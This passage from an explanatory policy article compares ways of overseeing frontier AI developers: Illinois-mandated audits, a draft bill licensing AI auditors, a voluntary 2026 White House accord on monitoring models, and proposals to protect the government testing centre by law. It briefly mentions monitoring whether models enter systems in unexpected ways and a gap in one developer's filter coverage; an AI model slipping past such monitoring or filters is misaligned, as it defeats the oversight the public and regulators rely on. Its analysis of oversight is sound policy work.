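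Illinois requires audits of developers, so a developer can't choose whether to let an outsider look. An audit can cover more of the company than a government test can, including whether the company follows its own safety procedures and where its filters are running. An audit might have caught the gap in Anthropic's coverage of contractor chats. But if a developer can choose and pay its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Private auditors also lack the classified knowledge of a weapons agency, and they may use different methods, which would make it hard to compare companies.

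A draft bill by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The government could withdraw the licence of an auditor that was too lenient with clients. But if the White House controlled CAISI, it could also use licences to punish auditors whose findings it disliked.

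### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on auditors but creates no legal duty to use them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It is one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to report to an independent committee of the board.

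On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration that by the end of the year they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will monitor whether models enter systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA.

This could be the quickest of these arrangements to start because it needs no legislation, and staff might speak freely to an auditor who reports to their own board. But it does little for independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. If an auditor's report goes only to the board, it may lead the company to fix problems, but it can't correct a misleading public claim.

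The government's role in enforcing the accord is still vague. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance, the Associated Press reported. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

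### Protecting the tester by law

None of these arrangements would restore CAISSI's public reports. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose mission of promoting business can conflict with testing products for danger. Transformer reports that these talks are preliminary.

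Moving the centre to another department would change which cabinet secretary could interfere, but would not prevent interference. Congress could do more by requiring the centre to publish a summary of each model assessment within, say, 60 days of the model's release, unless a named official gave a written reason for withholding it. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, and a company could still ask for redactions, but both would have to do so on the record. A fixed term for the director would also help, because staff who have seen the White House remove a director after four days may hesitate to send it bad news.
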